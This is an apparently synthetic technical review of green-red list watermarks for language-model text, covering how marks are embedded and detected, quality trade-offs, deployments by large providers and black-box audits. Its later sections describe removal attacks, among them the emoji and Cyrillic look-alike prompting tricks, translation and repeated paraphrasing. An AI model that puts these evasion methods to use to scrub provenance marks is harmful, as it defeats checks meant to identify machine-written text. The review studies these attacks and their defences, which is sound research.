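# Green-red list watermarks for AI-generated text: variants, attacks and limits

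## How text is marked and how the mark is detected

A green-red list watermark is a statistical signal in text written by a language model. At every word, the model's operator makes the model more likely to choose from a secret set of favoured words, which changes constantly. Readers see ordinary prose, but a program with the key can count the favoured words and compute how unlikely that count would be in text from any other source. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a way to recognise machine-written propaganda, schoolwork and web pages. The scheme is called KGW, after the surnames of its first three authors, and many later watermarks change only one part of it.

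### Writing the mark

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use, typically contains 50,000 or more. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit to get a weight, then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. Adding a constant to one logit therefore multiplies that token's weight by a fixed factor before the division. The program then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

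The watermark also uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and some input and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. The same key and input always give the same numbers, so two programs that share a key can derive the same random-looking split of the vocabulary without communicating.

KGW combines the two. To write each token:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
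2. The program feeds the key and the previous token into the pseudorandom function.
3. The output fixes a random split of the vocabulary. A fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens is green and the rest are red.
4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
5. Softmax and sampling proceed as they would without a mark.

The next token gets a new split because the previous token has changed. Here the split depends on one preceding token, though a designer can use a longer context or none. The model needs no retraining.

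Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter rule that bans red tokens outright. This makes detection very easy, because if half the vocabulary is green, a writer who doesn't know the lists avoids red for T tokens in a row with probability 1/2^T, which is negligible after a dozen or so words. But the rule causes problems when only one token fits. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", and if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else.

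The soft rule, with its added δ, mostly avoids this. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.39. If many continuations are equally good and green tokens hold 50% of the probability, their share rises to 7.39 × 0.5 / (7.39 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 88%. If one red token instead holds 99% and, in the worst case, all the other tokens are green, the red token keeps 0.99 / (0.99 + 7.39 × 0.01), or about 93%. The mark is therefore weaker when one token dominates than when many would do. The soft rule can still do some harm when one token dominates, because the model in this example departs from the obvious token about 7% of the time instead of 1%.

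### Counting the green tokens

The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes the green list at each position from the key and the preceding token, and counts how many tokens are green. It never runs the language model, so it is cheap. In unmarked text each token should be green with probability γ. For a text of T tokens, the detector computes

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. If the green share stays steady, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long has twice the z-score.

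In a 2023 experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, continue news articles for about 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Unmarked texts of that length would average 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The marked texts averaged 159.5, a z of about 8.4. The detection threshold was z = 4, or about 128 green tokens, which roughly 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should reach by chance. The detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts at δ = 2, 76.7% at δ = 1 and 99.6% at δ = 5.

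### False alarms from repeated text

The researchers saw at most one false positive in any run, but each run had only about 500 texts, far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. That rate was also known to be doubtful because the formula treats each token as an independent draw, while the same preceding token always produces the same green list. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green there every time. Suppose a human text of 200 tokens repeats a green pair like this 60 times, as a table or formatted list might, and half of the other 140 tokens are green. The green count is then 130 and z is 4.2, so the detector wrongly flags the text.

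In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) measured false positives by running the detector on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens under ten different keys, a million tests for each setting. The rate was well above the theoretical one. One passage, a repetitively formatted entry on a genus of insects, received a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which is the probability under the test of so high a green-token count arising by chance. Longer contexts brought the rates closer to theory because they repeat less often. But the researchers judged that a reliable p-value would take far more than eight tokens of context, and longer contexts make the mark easier to break by editing.

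Their better remedy is to count each sequence of context plus token only once and to replace the normal approximation behind z with the exact binomial distribution. Measured and theoretical rates then matched, except for a slight excess when one fixed list served the whole text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already proposed skipping repeats. They also argued that this can sharpen detection, because repeated sequences tend to be ones where the model had little choice. Their follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), confirmed the correction.

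Detectors that skip this step still make the error. *ByteMark* (2026), which marks bytes instead of tokens, measured false positives on human text at the loose threshold z > 2, where theory predicts a rate of 2.28%. When the detector counted every repeat, the rate was 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German.

The rarer marked text is, the lower the false-alarm rate must be. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, give the example of a million documents, of which one in a thousand is marked. A detector that catches 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others returns 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than half its alarms are right. A threshold of z = 4 would produce about 30 false alarms, if its nominal false-alarm rate holds.

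### Text that leaves no room for a mark

Missed texts have a different cause, which is low entropy. Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is, and it is near zero when only one token fits. After `for (i=0; i<n;`, for example, almost any programmer or model continues with `i++`. Memorised passages and templates such as date lines also have low entropy. The nudge toward green tokens changes little in such text, so the green count stays close to chance.

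Kirchenbauer and colleagues made this precise with a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

Here p_k is the probability of token k, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and m is a constant set by γ and δ: m = (1−γ)(e^δ−1) / (1 + (e^δ−1)γ). For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is about 0.76. If one token holds all the probability, S takes its lowest value, 1/(1+m), or about 0.57. If thousands of tokens share it equally, S is close to 1. The expected number of green tokens in a marked text is then at least

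[γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ−1)γ)] × T × S

with S averaged over the text. The bracket comes to 0.88 for these settings. The OPT texts had an average S of 0.807, which guarantees about 142 green tokens out of 200, and the observed 159.5 lies comfortably above that. At the lowest possible S the formula gives exactly 100, the count for unmarked text. The algebra works out this way for every γ and δ, so when the model has no choice at all, a larger δ guarantees nothing.

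In the experiment, every text the detector missed was among the quarter with the lowest spike entropy. One was a hockey report full of time stamps (z = 2.4), and another was a sports interview that the model reproduced nearly word for word from memory (z = −1.1).

News continuation by a small, old model is an easy test for the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues also tested KGW on answers from the chatbot Guanaco-7B, with γ = 0.25 and a comparable false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The detector caught 41% of the answers at δ = 2, 77% at δ = 3 and 88% at δ = 4. Chat answers probably leave less freedom in word choice than open-ended news prose, so figures like these are a better starting point for choosing δ for an assistant.

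Other designs also depend on entropy. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) found a strong correlation between entropy and the expected green share across a variety of watermarks. Cryptographic schemes whose marked text no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary output need entropy too. In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) note that for such a mark to survive edits to a constant fraction of the text, earlier schemes needed many tokens whose entropy grew with the size of the vocabulary. Their own construction needs only one bit of entropy, as in a coin flip, in a constant fraction of the tokens. In exchange, its main guarantee covers random substitutions but not edits by someone who chooses which tokens to change.

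### SWEET: marking only where there is a choice

Code is hard to watermark because programs are short and full of forced tokens, and one wrong token can break them. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) proposed SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding), which computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each step and applies the KGW nudge only when the entropy is above a threshold. The detector applies the same threshold and uses the same z formula, but T and the green count now include only high-entropy tokens. Forced tokens therefore no longer dilute the green share, and the nudge no longer causes the model to get them wrong.

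The researchers compared SWEET with KGW on StarCoder, an open model for code, using three sets of Python problems with automatic tests. With either scheme, making the mark easier to detect can leave fewer working programs, so they made two comparisons. First they allowed a loss of roughly 10% of the working programs and measured the share of marked programs detected, with under 5% false positives. Then they required an AUROC of at least 0.9, meaning a randomly chosen marked program outscores a randomly chosen human-written one at least 90% of the time, and measured how many programs still passed their tests.

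| Problem set | Detected, KGW | Detected, SWEET | Pass, unmarked | Pass, KGW | Pass, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 40.2% | 83.5% | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 17.8% | 59.0% | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 15.2% | 38.4% | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

On DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, KGW at the stronger setting reduced the number of working programs by two thirds. SWEET did much better but still reduced it by more than a quarter.

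Detection takes more computation with SWEET because the detector must compute entropies to know which tokens to count. For that it needs a language model and, ideally, the prompt that produced the code. Lee and colleagues found that using a generic prompt instead lowered accuracy but kept SWEET ahead of KGW. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could be used to check the output of the 13-billion-parameter version with little loss, perhaps because the two share their training data. The entropy threshold also needs tuning, because setting it too high leaves too few tokens to count. *CATMark* (2025) makes the threshold depend on the context.

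Skipping low-entropy tokens only at detection is less effective. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested this on passages of Dickens that a model had rephrased to add the watermark. It helped in only some configurations, by at most 20%.

### The price of a stronger mark

A larger δ makes detection easier but lowers the quality of the text. Two benchmarks from 2023 estimate the loss in quality, but their results on ordinary prose seem irreconcilable.

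Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) argued in *WaterBench* that the quality of two watermarks can be meaningfully compared only when both are equally detectable. They tuned KGW and three related watermarks until the detector caught an average of 95% of marked texts across nine tasks, scored the answers, and then repeated the test at 70%. KGW with the soft rule cut the average score of Llama2-7B-chat by 62% at the 95% setting and by 34% at the 70% setting. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the unmarked model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 54.7% of cases, but preferred the marked model's answers in only 0.6% at the 95% setting. Three human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4's verdicts at the 70% setting.

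Averaging across the tasks explains much of these poor results. Four of the nine tasks have reference answers of fewer than ten words on average. With γ = 0.5, even an all-green text needs 16 tokens to reach z = 4, but with γ = 0.1 it needs only two. A search for settings that detect very short answers will therefore tend towards small green lists and a large δ, which damage every other task. In the 70% round, the detector caught all of the long-form answers, which lost only 9% of their score, but none of the answers to short factual questions.

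Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of WaterBench in *Mark My Words*. They instead capped the loss of quality at 1%, as rated by a judge model, and measured how many tokens the detector needed. They also measured resistance to tampering by combining how often the mark survived simple edits with how much those edits reduced quality. They tested more than 1,200 combinations of scheme and settings on book reports, stories and invented news. KGW performed best at the usual sampling temperatures, with detection requiring a median of 50 to 60 tokens. Translating the text into Russian and back seldom removed the mark, but paraphrasing it with GPT-3.5 did so at least 60% of the time.

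The figure of 50 to 60 tokens is for a false-positive rate of 2%, which corresponds to a z of about 2. Because z grows with the square root of length, a threshold of 4 would need roughly four times as many tokens. The result also did not carry over to structured output. On programming problems, the share of correct solutions fell from 17.5% to 11%, and the detector recognised only 40% of the marked programs. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 made 5 to 10% more mistakes.

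The two benchmarks agree that for code and short answers, KGW either lowers quality too much or goes undetected. For longer prose, Piet and colleagues have the more useful procedure, which is to set the tolerable loss of quality first and then find the length at which detection becomes reliable. They recommend δ of at least 2 and γ = 0.5. The evidence on γ conflicts, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues got their best trade-off at 0.1. However, they measured quality by perplexity, which is based on how improbable a text is under another model and is a weak measure of whether an answer is good.

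KGW no longer offers the best trade-off between detection and text quality. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) proved that KGW's method, adding a constant to the green logits, is optimal under a limit on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. But KL divergence is only a proxy for quality. When they limited perplexity instead, they obtained schemes with better detection at equal text quality, and the best one kept its advantage when they measured quality by benchmark accuracy. With that scheme, however, the model gives the same answer every time for a given prompt and key, whereas KGW preserves more of the model's variety.

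Watermarks can also introduce errors that quality scores miss. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested KGW and four other watermarks on medical questions, at strengths where the detector caught at least 99% of marked answers with 1% false positives. Accuracy mostly held, but some models lost much more than others. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, lost 17.4 percentage points, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 of the same size stayed stable. The 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 lost only 0.7 points under KGW, yet the share of its answers that were correct but relied on faulty reasoning or terminology rose from 11.4% to 20.9%. Another language model judged the answers. Its counts of invented medical terms agreed well with a physician's, but its counts of misused terms agreed less well. A small follow-up experiment suggests that a nudge at the single token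 where the model commits to a diagnosis can redirect everything it writes afterwards, while barely changing a score averaged over all tokens.

Newer schemes can preserve quality better on general questions. *TextSeal* (2026) reports no meaningful difference in quality over 6,000 multilingual question-answer pairs. Rieff and colleagues found that KGW can also preserve quality in models that reason at length before they answer, if only the final answer is marked. The answer's quality then matched that of the unmarked model on every measure. When they marked the reasoning as well, at δ = 5, the output grew by 36 to 69%, much of it circular self-correction.

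## Choosing what sets the green list and what the mark carries

The designer of a green-red watermark chooses which part of the preceding text the pseudorandom function reads. This is usually measured by the context width, h, the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. KGW-1 uses one token and KGW-4 uses four. At h = 0, every position uses the same list. A wide context makes the lists hard to learn from samples of marked text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 possible contexts at h = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ at h = 4, where an observer rarely sees the same list twice. But with a wide context, changing one word causes the detector to recompute several lists incorrectly.

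### What an edit does at each context width

Suppose a marked text has 200 tokens, of which 80% are green, with γ = 0.5. Its z-score is (160 − 100) / √50, or about 8.5. Someone then replaces tokens at random, each with an independent 25% chance. A token keeps its mark only if it and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, so the share that keeps the mark is 0.75^(h+1). The remaining tokens are green half the time, as in unmarked text.

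| Context width | Tokens that keep the mark | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 75% | 6.4 |
| h = 1 | 56% | 4.8 |
| h = 4 | 24% | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 4, the detector would usually still flag the text at h = 0 or 1 and miss it at h = 4. These results depend heavily on the independence assumption. If the editor instead rewrote one block of 50 tokens in the middle, KGW-4 would lose the signal only in that block and the four tokens after it, and z would be about 6.2.

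Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a compromise in their follow-up work. The function hashes each of the h preceding tokens separately and uses only the smallest hash, so an edit changes the list only if it changes that hash. Under the assumptions above, z at h = 4 would be about 4.1 instead of 2.0. However, each list again depends on a single token, so there are at most as many lists as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

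### Unigram-Watermark: one list for everything

In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) chose h = 0, so their Unigram-Watermark splits the vocabulary once and keeps the same green list at every step. It otherwise works like KGW. They proved that it withstands twice as many edits as KGW.

The factor of two arises because replacing a token under KGW-1 can change both its own colour and the list for the next token, while with a fixed list it can change only its own colour. In the 200-token example, an editor who knew all the lists would have to reduce the green count from 160 to 128 to bring z below 4. That takes 32 replacements with a fixed list, but could take as few as 16 with KGW-1.

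The guarantee holds whatever the editor knows or can compute, as long as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements stays below the bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little assurance against paraphrasing by another model, which can change most of the tokens while keeping the meaning.

A fixed green list can cause false positives because every language uses some tokens far more than others. Suppose ten very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up 40% of an unmarked text in equal shares, and the key puts seven of them on the green list. About one key in six makes at least seven of them green. If half of the remaining tokens are green, the green share of the text is 58%. This gives a z of 2.3 at 200 tokens, but 4.5 at 800 tokens, which is high enough for the detector to flag the unmarked text. Under KGW-1, the colour of "the" changes with the token before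 it, so these imbalances mostly average out.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantees on detection errors therefore depend on how diverse the text is as well as how long it is. They also describe an alternative detector that counts each distinct token once, but tests by Fernandez and colleagues showed that this only partly helps. Zhao and colleagues accept that a fixed list is easier to guess, and suggest replacing it occasionally.

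### SIR: a list computed from meaning

In *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) built SIR, a watermark whose green list depends on the meaning of the preceding text. The list can therefore change throughout a document and still stay much the same when an editor swaps in a synonym.

At each step, a separate language model turns all the preceding text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small trained network then turns the embedding into a value for each token in the vocabulary, usually close to +1 or −1. The program multiplies these values by δ and adds the results to the logits, so tokens with positive values act as the green list. The detector recomputes the values and averages them over the tokens in the text. In unmarked text, the average should be near zero.

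The researchers trained the network towards two goals. First, texts should get similar values if, and only if, their embeddings are similar. This needs deliberate training because the embeddings of ordinary texts are all fairly alike. Second, the values should balance, with about half the vocabulary positive for any given text and each token positive about half the time. Without this balance, SIR would have the same trouble with common words as a fixed list.

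SIR was tested on continuations of web text that LLaMA-7B and two OPT models generated, and that GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, then paraphrased. It withstood paraphrasing better than KGW with wide contexts.

Semantic watermarks require a second model, the embedding model, to run for every token. It can run alongside the main model, since both need only the preceding text, so it need not add much delay. But the detector needs the embedding model too, whereas KGW's detector only computes hashes. *TextSeal* left semantic watermarks out of its comparisons on the grounds that the extra encoder makes them harder to deploy.

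### MPAC: a mark that carries a message

The marks described so far show only whether a text is watermarked. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number or a model version. Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) proposed MPAC (Multi-bit watermark via Position Allocation) in *Advancing Beyond Identification*. It keeps KGW's nudge but uses the message to choose the green list. For each token, the pseudorandom function picks one position in the message and splits the vocabulary into equal lists. The digit at that position determines which list is green.

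Each digit carries one bit with two lists and two bits with four (γ = 0.25). To read the message, the detector recomputes the position and the split for every token, then counts the tokens in each list separately for each position. The list with the most tokens at each position gives the digit.

Longer messages are harder to read accurately because each bit gets fewer tokens. In a 200-token text with two lists, 70% of tokens might fall in the selected list. An 8-bit message has 25 tokens per bit if they divide evenly, and a majority vote gets each bit right about 98% of the time. A 40-bit message has only five tokens per bit, and the accuracy per bit drops to 84%. The chance of reading the whole message correctly falls from 87% to less than one in a thousand, unless the designer uses some of the bits for error correction.

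Having fewer tokens per bit also makes it harder to tell whether text is marked at all. For each position in the message, the detector counts the tokens in whichever list has the most, and in unmarked text some list always leads by chance. With 25 tokens per bit, the leading lists hold an average of 58% of the tokens in unmarked text. With five, they hold 69%, close to the 75% expected in marked text.

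*QuantileMark* (2026) examines how some messages can lower text quality more than others. Suppose one list holds 90% of the probability at some step and the other holds 10%. With δ = 2, a message that selects the likelier list raises its share to about 98.5%, which changes little, but a message that selects the other list raises that list's share from 10% to about 45%. Two users who send the same prompt could therefore get answers of different quality because the mark encodes different user numbers. The lists change with the context, so the difference partly averages out in long texts, but a short answer may have only a few such steps.

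### Marks that preserve the distribution

KGW changes the model's word choice even on average over all possible keys. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the likelier word has a probability of 98.5% when it alone is green, 55% when it alone is red, and 90% when both have the same colour. The average over many keys is 83%, so KGW systematically favours less likely words.

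A distribution-preserving watermark, also called unbiased or distortion-free, avoids this. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the added δ with a different way of changing probabilities. In one version, the key and context determine a pseudorandom order for the vocabulary. The program then removes the first half of the total probability in that order and doubles what remains. Any order is as likely as its reverse, and whatever probability a token loses in one order it gains in the reverse.

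DiPmark, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), makes the change adjustable with a parameter α between 0 and 0.5. It removes the first α of the probability, doubles the last α, and leaves the middle unchanged. At α = 0.5, it is the same as the half-and-half rule. The table shows both rules for three possible next words.

| | warm | mild | cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
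| Half removed, order warm, mild, cool | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Half removed, order cool, mild, warm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DiPmark at α = 0.3, order warm, mild, cool | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| DiPmark at α = 0.3, order cool, mild, warm | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Each pair of rows averages exactly to the model's own probabilities. DiPmark is still a green-red scheme, because its detector treats the later part of each order as the green list and counts how many tokens come from it. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model.

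A watermark can also carry a message and remain unbiased. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) describes a multi-bit scheme with several layers. Each layer's change averages out over keys, and combining the layers makes the mark easier to detect.

An operator normally uses a particular key, and under that key even an "unbiased" watermark changes the token probabilities, as the table shows. The guarantee also applies to each token separately, not necessarily to the whole text. If the same context occurs twice in an answer, the key produces the same preference both times, so the two choices are not independent. *TextSeal* describes the remedy, repeated-context masking, which marks a context only the first time it occurs and samples normally after that. The expected distribution of a complete answer then matches the unmarked model's.

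An unbiased watermark does not guarantee varied output. In the Gumbel-max scheme, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised at OpenAI in 2022, the key and context assign each token v a pseudorandom number R_v between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for it. Averaged over all keys, the program picks each token with probability exactly p_v, but with any one key it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

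### What the large providers use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all chosen unbiased marks of this kind over KGW's fixed δ. Google's is SynthID-Text, which runs in all its Gemini text models, according to Aaronson in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *How Claude's text watermark works*, that Claude would use a version of the same method.

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. In its simplest form, the program draws two candidates from the model's distribution, and the key and context determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The tokens that score 1 are in effect a green list with γ = 0.5. If a word has probability p and the only other possible word has the opposite score, the first word wins with probability 1 − (1−p)² when it scores 1 and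 p² when it scores 0. A word with a 50% chance therefore wins 75% of the time under one key and 25% under another. Averaged over keys, its probability is still p. The full method uses several rounds, each with its own key. When the model is certain of the next token, all the candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing.

Anthropic says its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites a Google DeepMind experiment on live Gemini traffic, which found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The mark carries no information about users or their chats. By late 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness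 of word choice. The marking applies worldwide, but only approved organisations can use the detector.

OpenAI announced its mark in October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, in response to the EU AI Act's requirement that generated text be identifiable by machine. 樊 (2026) describes the method, textGrain, in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, based on an interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li. In Li's simplified example, which resembles a one-round tournament, half the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and half give it 30%, so the average stays at 50%. But any one key makes the choice of word less random, and textGrain measures that loss as entropy and keeps it within a set limit. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that developers could switch the mark on immediately and that ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry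 it within weeks. OpenAI's detector reports only whether a mark is present and does not identify the user.

Other recent designs take the same approach, including *TextSeal2* (2026) and the scheme in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), which builds on Gumbel-max sampling.

### Whether an outsider can notice the mark

A commenter objected that Anthropic's watermark adulterates Claude's writing, and Aaronson replied that users cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones. His reply is convincing for someone who reads a single answer, but someone who can query the model thousands of times has more evidence for telling them apart, because the same key and context always favour the same words.

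Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) built a test on this in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. They ask the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I ate", followed by one digit repeated several times, which becomes the context for the choice. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gives the underlying model of a word's logit:

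observed logit = x⁰/τ + δ′(context) + noise

Here x⁰ is the model's preference for the word before watermarking, and τ is the temperature. The watermark adds the shift δ′, which depends only on the context. In KGW, δ′ is +δ/τ, −δ/τ or zero, depending on the colours of the word and its competitors. Without a watermark, δ′ is always zero.

Ten opening phrases and nine digits make a grid of 90 cells, with a row for each phrase and a column for each digit. The tester samples every cell repeatedly, estimates the logit of the model's preferred word, and subtracts each row's median to remove preferences that come from the phrase. The tester then flags unusually high or low cells. A watermark should push the cells in a column the same way, so the test's score, S, is high when flags of one kind fill some columns and are missing from others. Shuffling the cells thousands of times shows how often chance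 would produce such a score. The test found KGW-style marks and SynthID-Text on models the researchers had marked themselves. It found nothing on commercial models, but no provider had said those were marked.

Desyatirikov tried the test on Claude, a commercial model whose provider says it is watermarked. In September 2026, ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1 all failed to find a watermark. One was uninformative because the model nearly always chose the same word, but in the other nine its word choice varied. The same test easily detected standard SynthID-Text on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model (S = 9, against 1 without the mark).

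Desyatirikov found one way this could happen. The test puts the context in the prompt and has the model copy it. If the watermark's masking also counts contexts in the prompt, the copied context is a repeat, and the program leaves the next word unmarked. Changing this one detail on Qwen brought S down from 9 to 1, although the watermark still worked elsewhere in the text. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude does the same.

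Two redesigns meant to avoid the problem gave positive results on unmarked models. One described the digits in the prompt ("twelve copies of digit 3") instead of showing them. It gave a positive result on unmarked Qwen because naming a digit changes which fruit the model prefers. The other compared two choices within one answer. It worked on Qwen but gave positive results on both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was unmarked at the time.

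The final version showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so the model had to compose the context itself. Only the last digit varied. Fable scored S = 4 (p = 0.0005), while Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also unmarked then, scored 1. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, which could create a false pattern. Desyatirikov's plan, fixed in advance, ruled out a positive finding in that case, so the result was inconclusive. A later check gave a further reason for caution, because the preferred word's average share varied across the digits about as much on an unmarked 8-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.59) as on Fable (0.57).

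By November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked, and Desyatirikov ran the same prompts again. On Sonnet 5, the variation had risen from 0.12 to 0.47 with no refusals, and the digits affected its choices much as they affected Fable's (a correlation of 0.86). Two newer marked models showed a similar pattern. This comparison is stronger evidence than the original result, because a natural preference for certain digits would not explain why Sonnet 5 changed after Anthropic began marking it. But Sonnet 5's main test score fell in the plan's inconclusive range, and Haiku 4.5 still showed no effect. Haiku 4.5's mark may be unreliable at unusual sampling settings, but the audit used the defaults. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation for the pattern on Fable. Confirming that Fable's answers carry a mark would require Anthropic's detector,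 which was not available for the audit.

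## Testing whether the mark can be removed

Removal, also called scrubbing, means changing marked text until the detector stops flagging it. Rewriting everything from scratch always works, so a test is informative only if readers know what tools the remover had and how good the text was afterwards. The simplest methods need only a prompt and a find-and-replace command. Others need a translator, a paraphrasing model or a model that can judge quality.

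### Tricks that need no second model

The emoji attack, which the prompt engineer Riley Goodside publicised in January 2023, happens during generation. The user asks the model for an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis and leaves the words unchanged. Under KGW-1, the program computes each word's green list from the emoji before it. The detector receives the text without emojis, so it computes the list from the previous word and gets an unrelated one. Each word is then green with probability γ, as in unmarked text, and z falls to about zero.

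A wider context does not help. The smallest-hash version of KGW-4 does slightly better, because two of the four tokens it reads before each word are words that the detector also reads. If every word and emoji is a single, distinct token, the detector reconstructs about a third of the lists correctly. In the earlier 200-token example, that would lower z from 8.5 to about 2.8. Zhao and colleagues' Unigram-Watermark is unaffected because it uses one fixed list, so a word that was green after an emoji is still green once the emoji is removed.

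A fixed list does not protect against every trick of this kind. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a prompt that makes the model replace one Latin letter with a Cyrillic look-alike. The user later restores the Latin letter, which changes the tokens and therefore their colours under any list.

The researchers considered such prompts the strongest attacks they knew of. The user has to pay for extra tokens, and the model has to follow an odd rule without writing worse. Following the rule is probably easier for current assistants than it was for the ChatGPT of December 2022. The proposed defence is to train the model to refuse such requests, but a complete list of them is hard to write because many reversible formats have innocent uses, such as one word per line for a vocabulary exercise.

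Changing characters in finished text is easier to counter. Replacing the "i" and "s" in "Lighthouse" with Cyrillic look-alikes turns two tokens into nine and disrupts the count of green tokens, and invisible zero-width characters have a similar effect. A detector can convert the look-alikes and strip the invisible characters before it splits the text into tokens. It cannot undo the emoji attack this way, because the deleted emojis leave no trace.

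### Translation

In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether machine translation removes the mark. The model answers in one language, and the remover translates the answer into another. Nearly every token changes, so under KGW the colours in the new text are random. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, with no measurable loss in the quality of the answers. Piet and colleagues had found that translating a text into Russian and back seldom removed KGW's mark. The results are compatible because translating back restores many of the original words.

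Computing the list from meaning, as SIR does, only partly protects the mark against translation. The French context may produce the same values as the English one, but "maison" can still be red where "house" was green. X-SIR, a defence by He and colleagues, uses a bilingual dictionary to group words with the same meaning and gives every word in a group the same value. This raised the AUROC after translation from 0.67 to 0.88. X-SIR works only for languages and words in the dictionary, and many tokens are word fragments with no translation of their own.

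### Paraphrasing and the length of the text

The mildest test that uses a model and keeps the text in the same language replaces words one at a time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues masked random words in 500 marked texts of about 200 tokens each and had T5-Large, a small model from 2020, fill each gap with a word other than the original. Replacing 10% of the tokens lowered the AUROC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% weakened the mark much more but also tripled the text's perplexity.

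*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser that rewrites whole sentences. It was trained on different English translations of the same novels, and its user can set how many words to change and how much of the content to reorder. At the strongest setting, detection of KGW on text from GPT-2 XL fell from 100% to 57%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paraphrased text lost little meaning, by an automatic measure.

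Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no watermark. The provider searches everything its model has written for passages with the same meaning as the suspect text. This caught 80 to 97% of paraphrased texts, again with 1% false positives, but it requires the provider to store its users' outputs.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, fed DIPPER's output back into DIPPER for five rounds. On passages of about 300 tokens from the model OPT-13B, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99% to about 10%. Human raters still found most of the results well written, but rated them lower on preserving the original content than on grammar.

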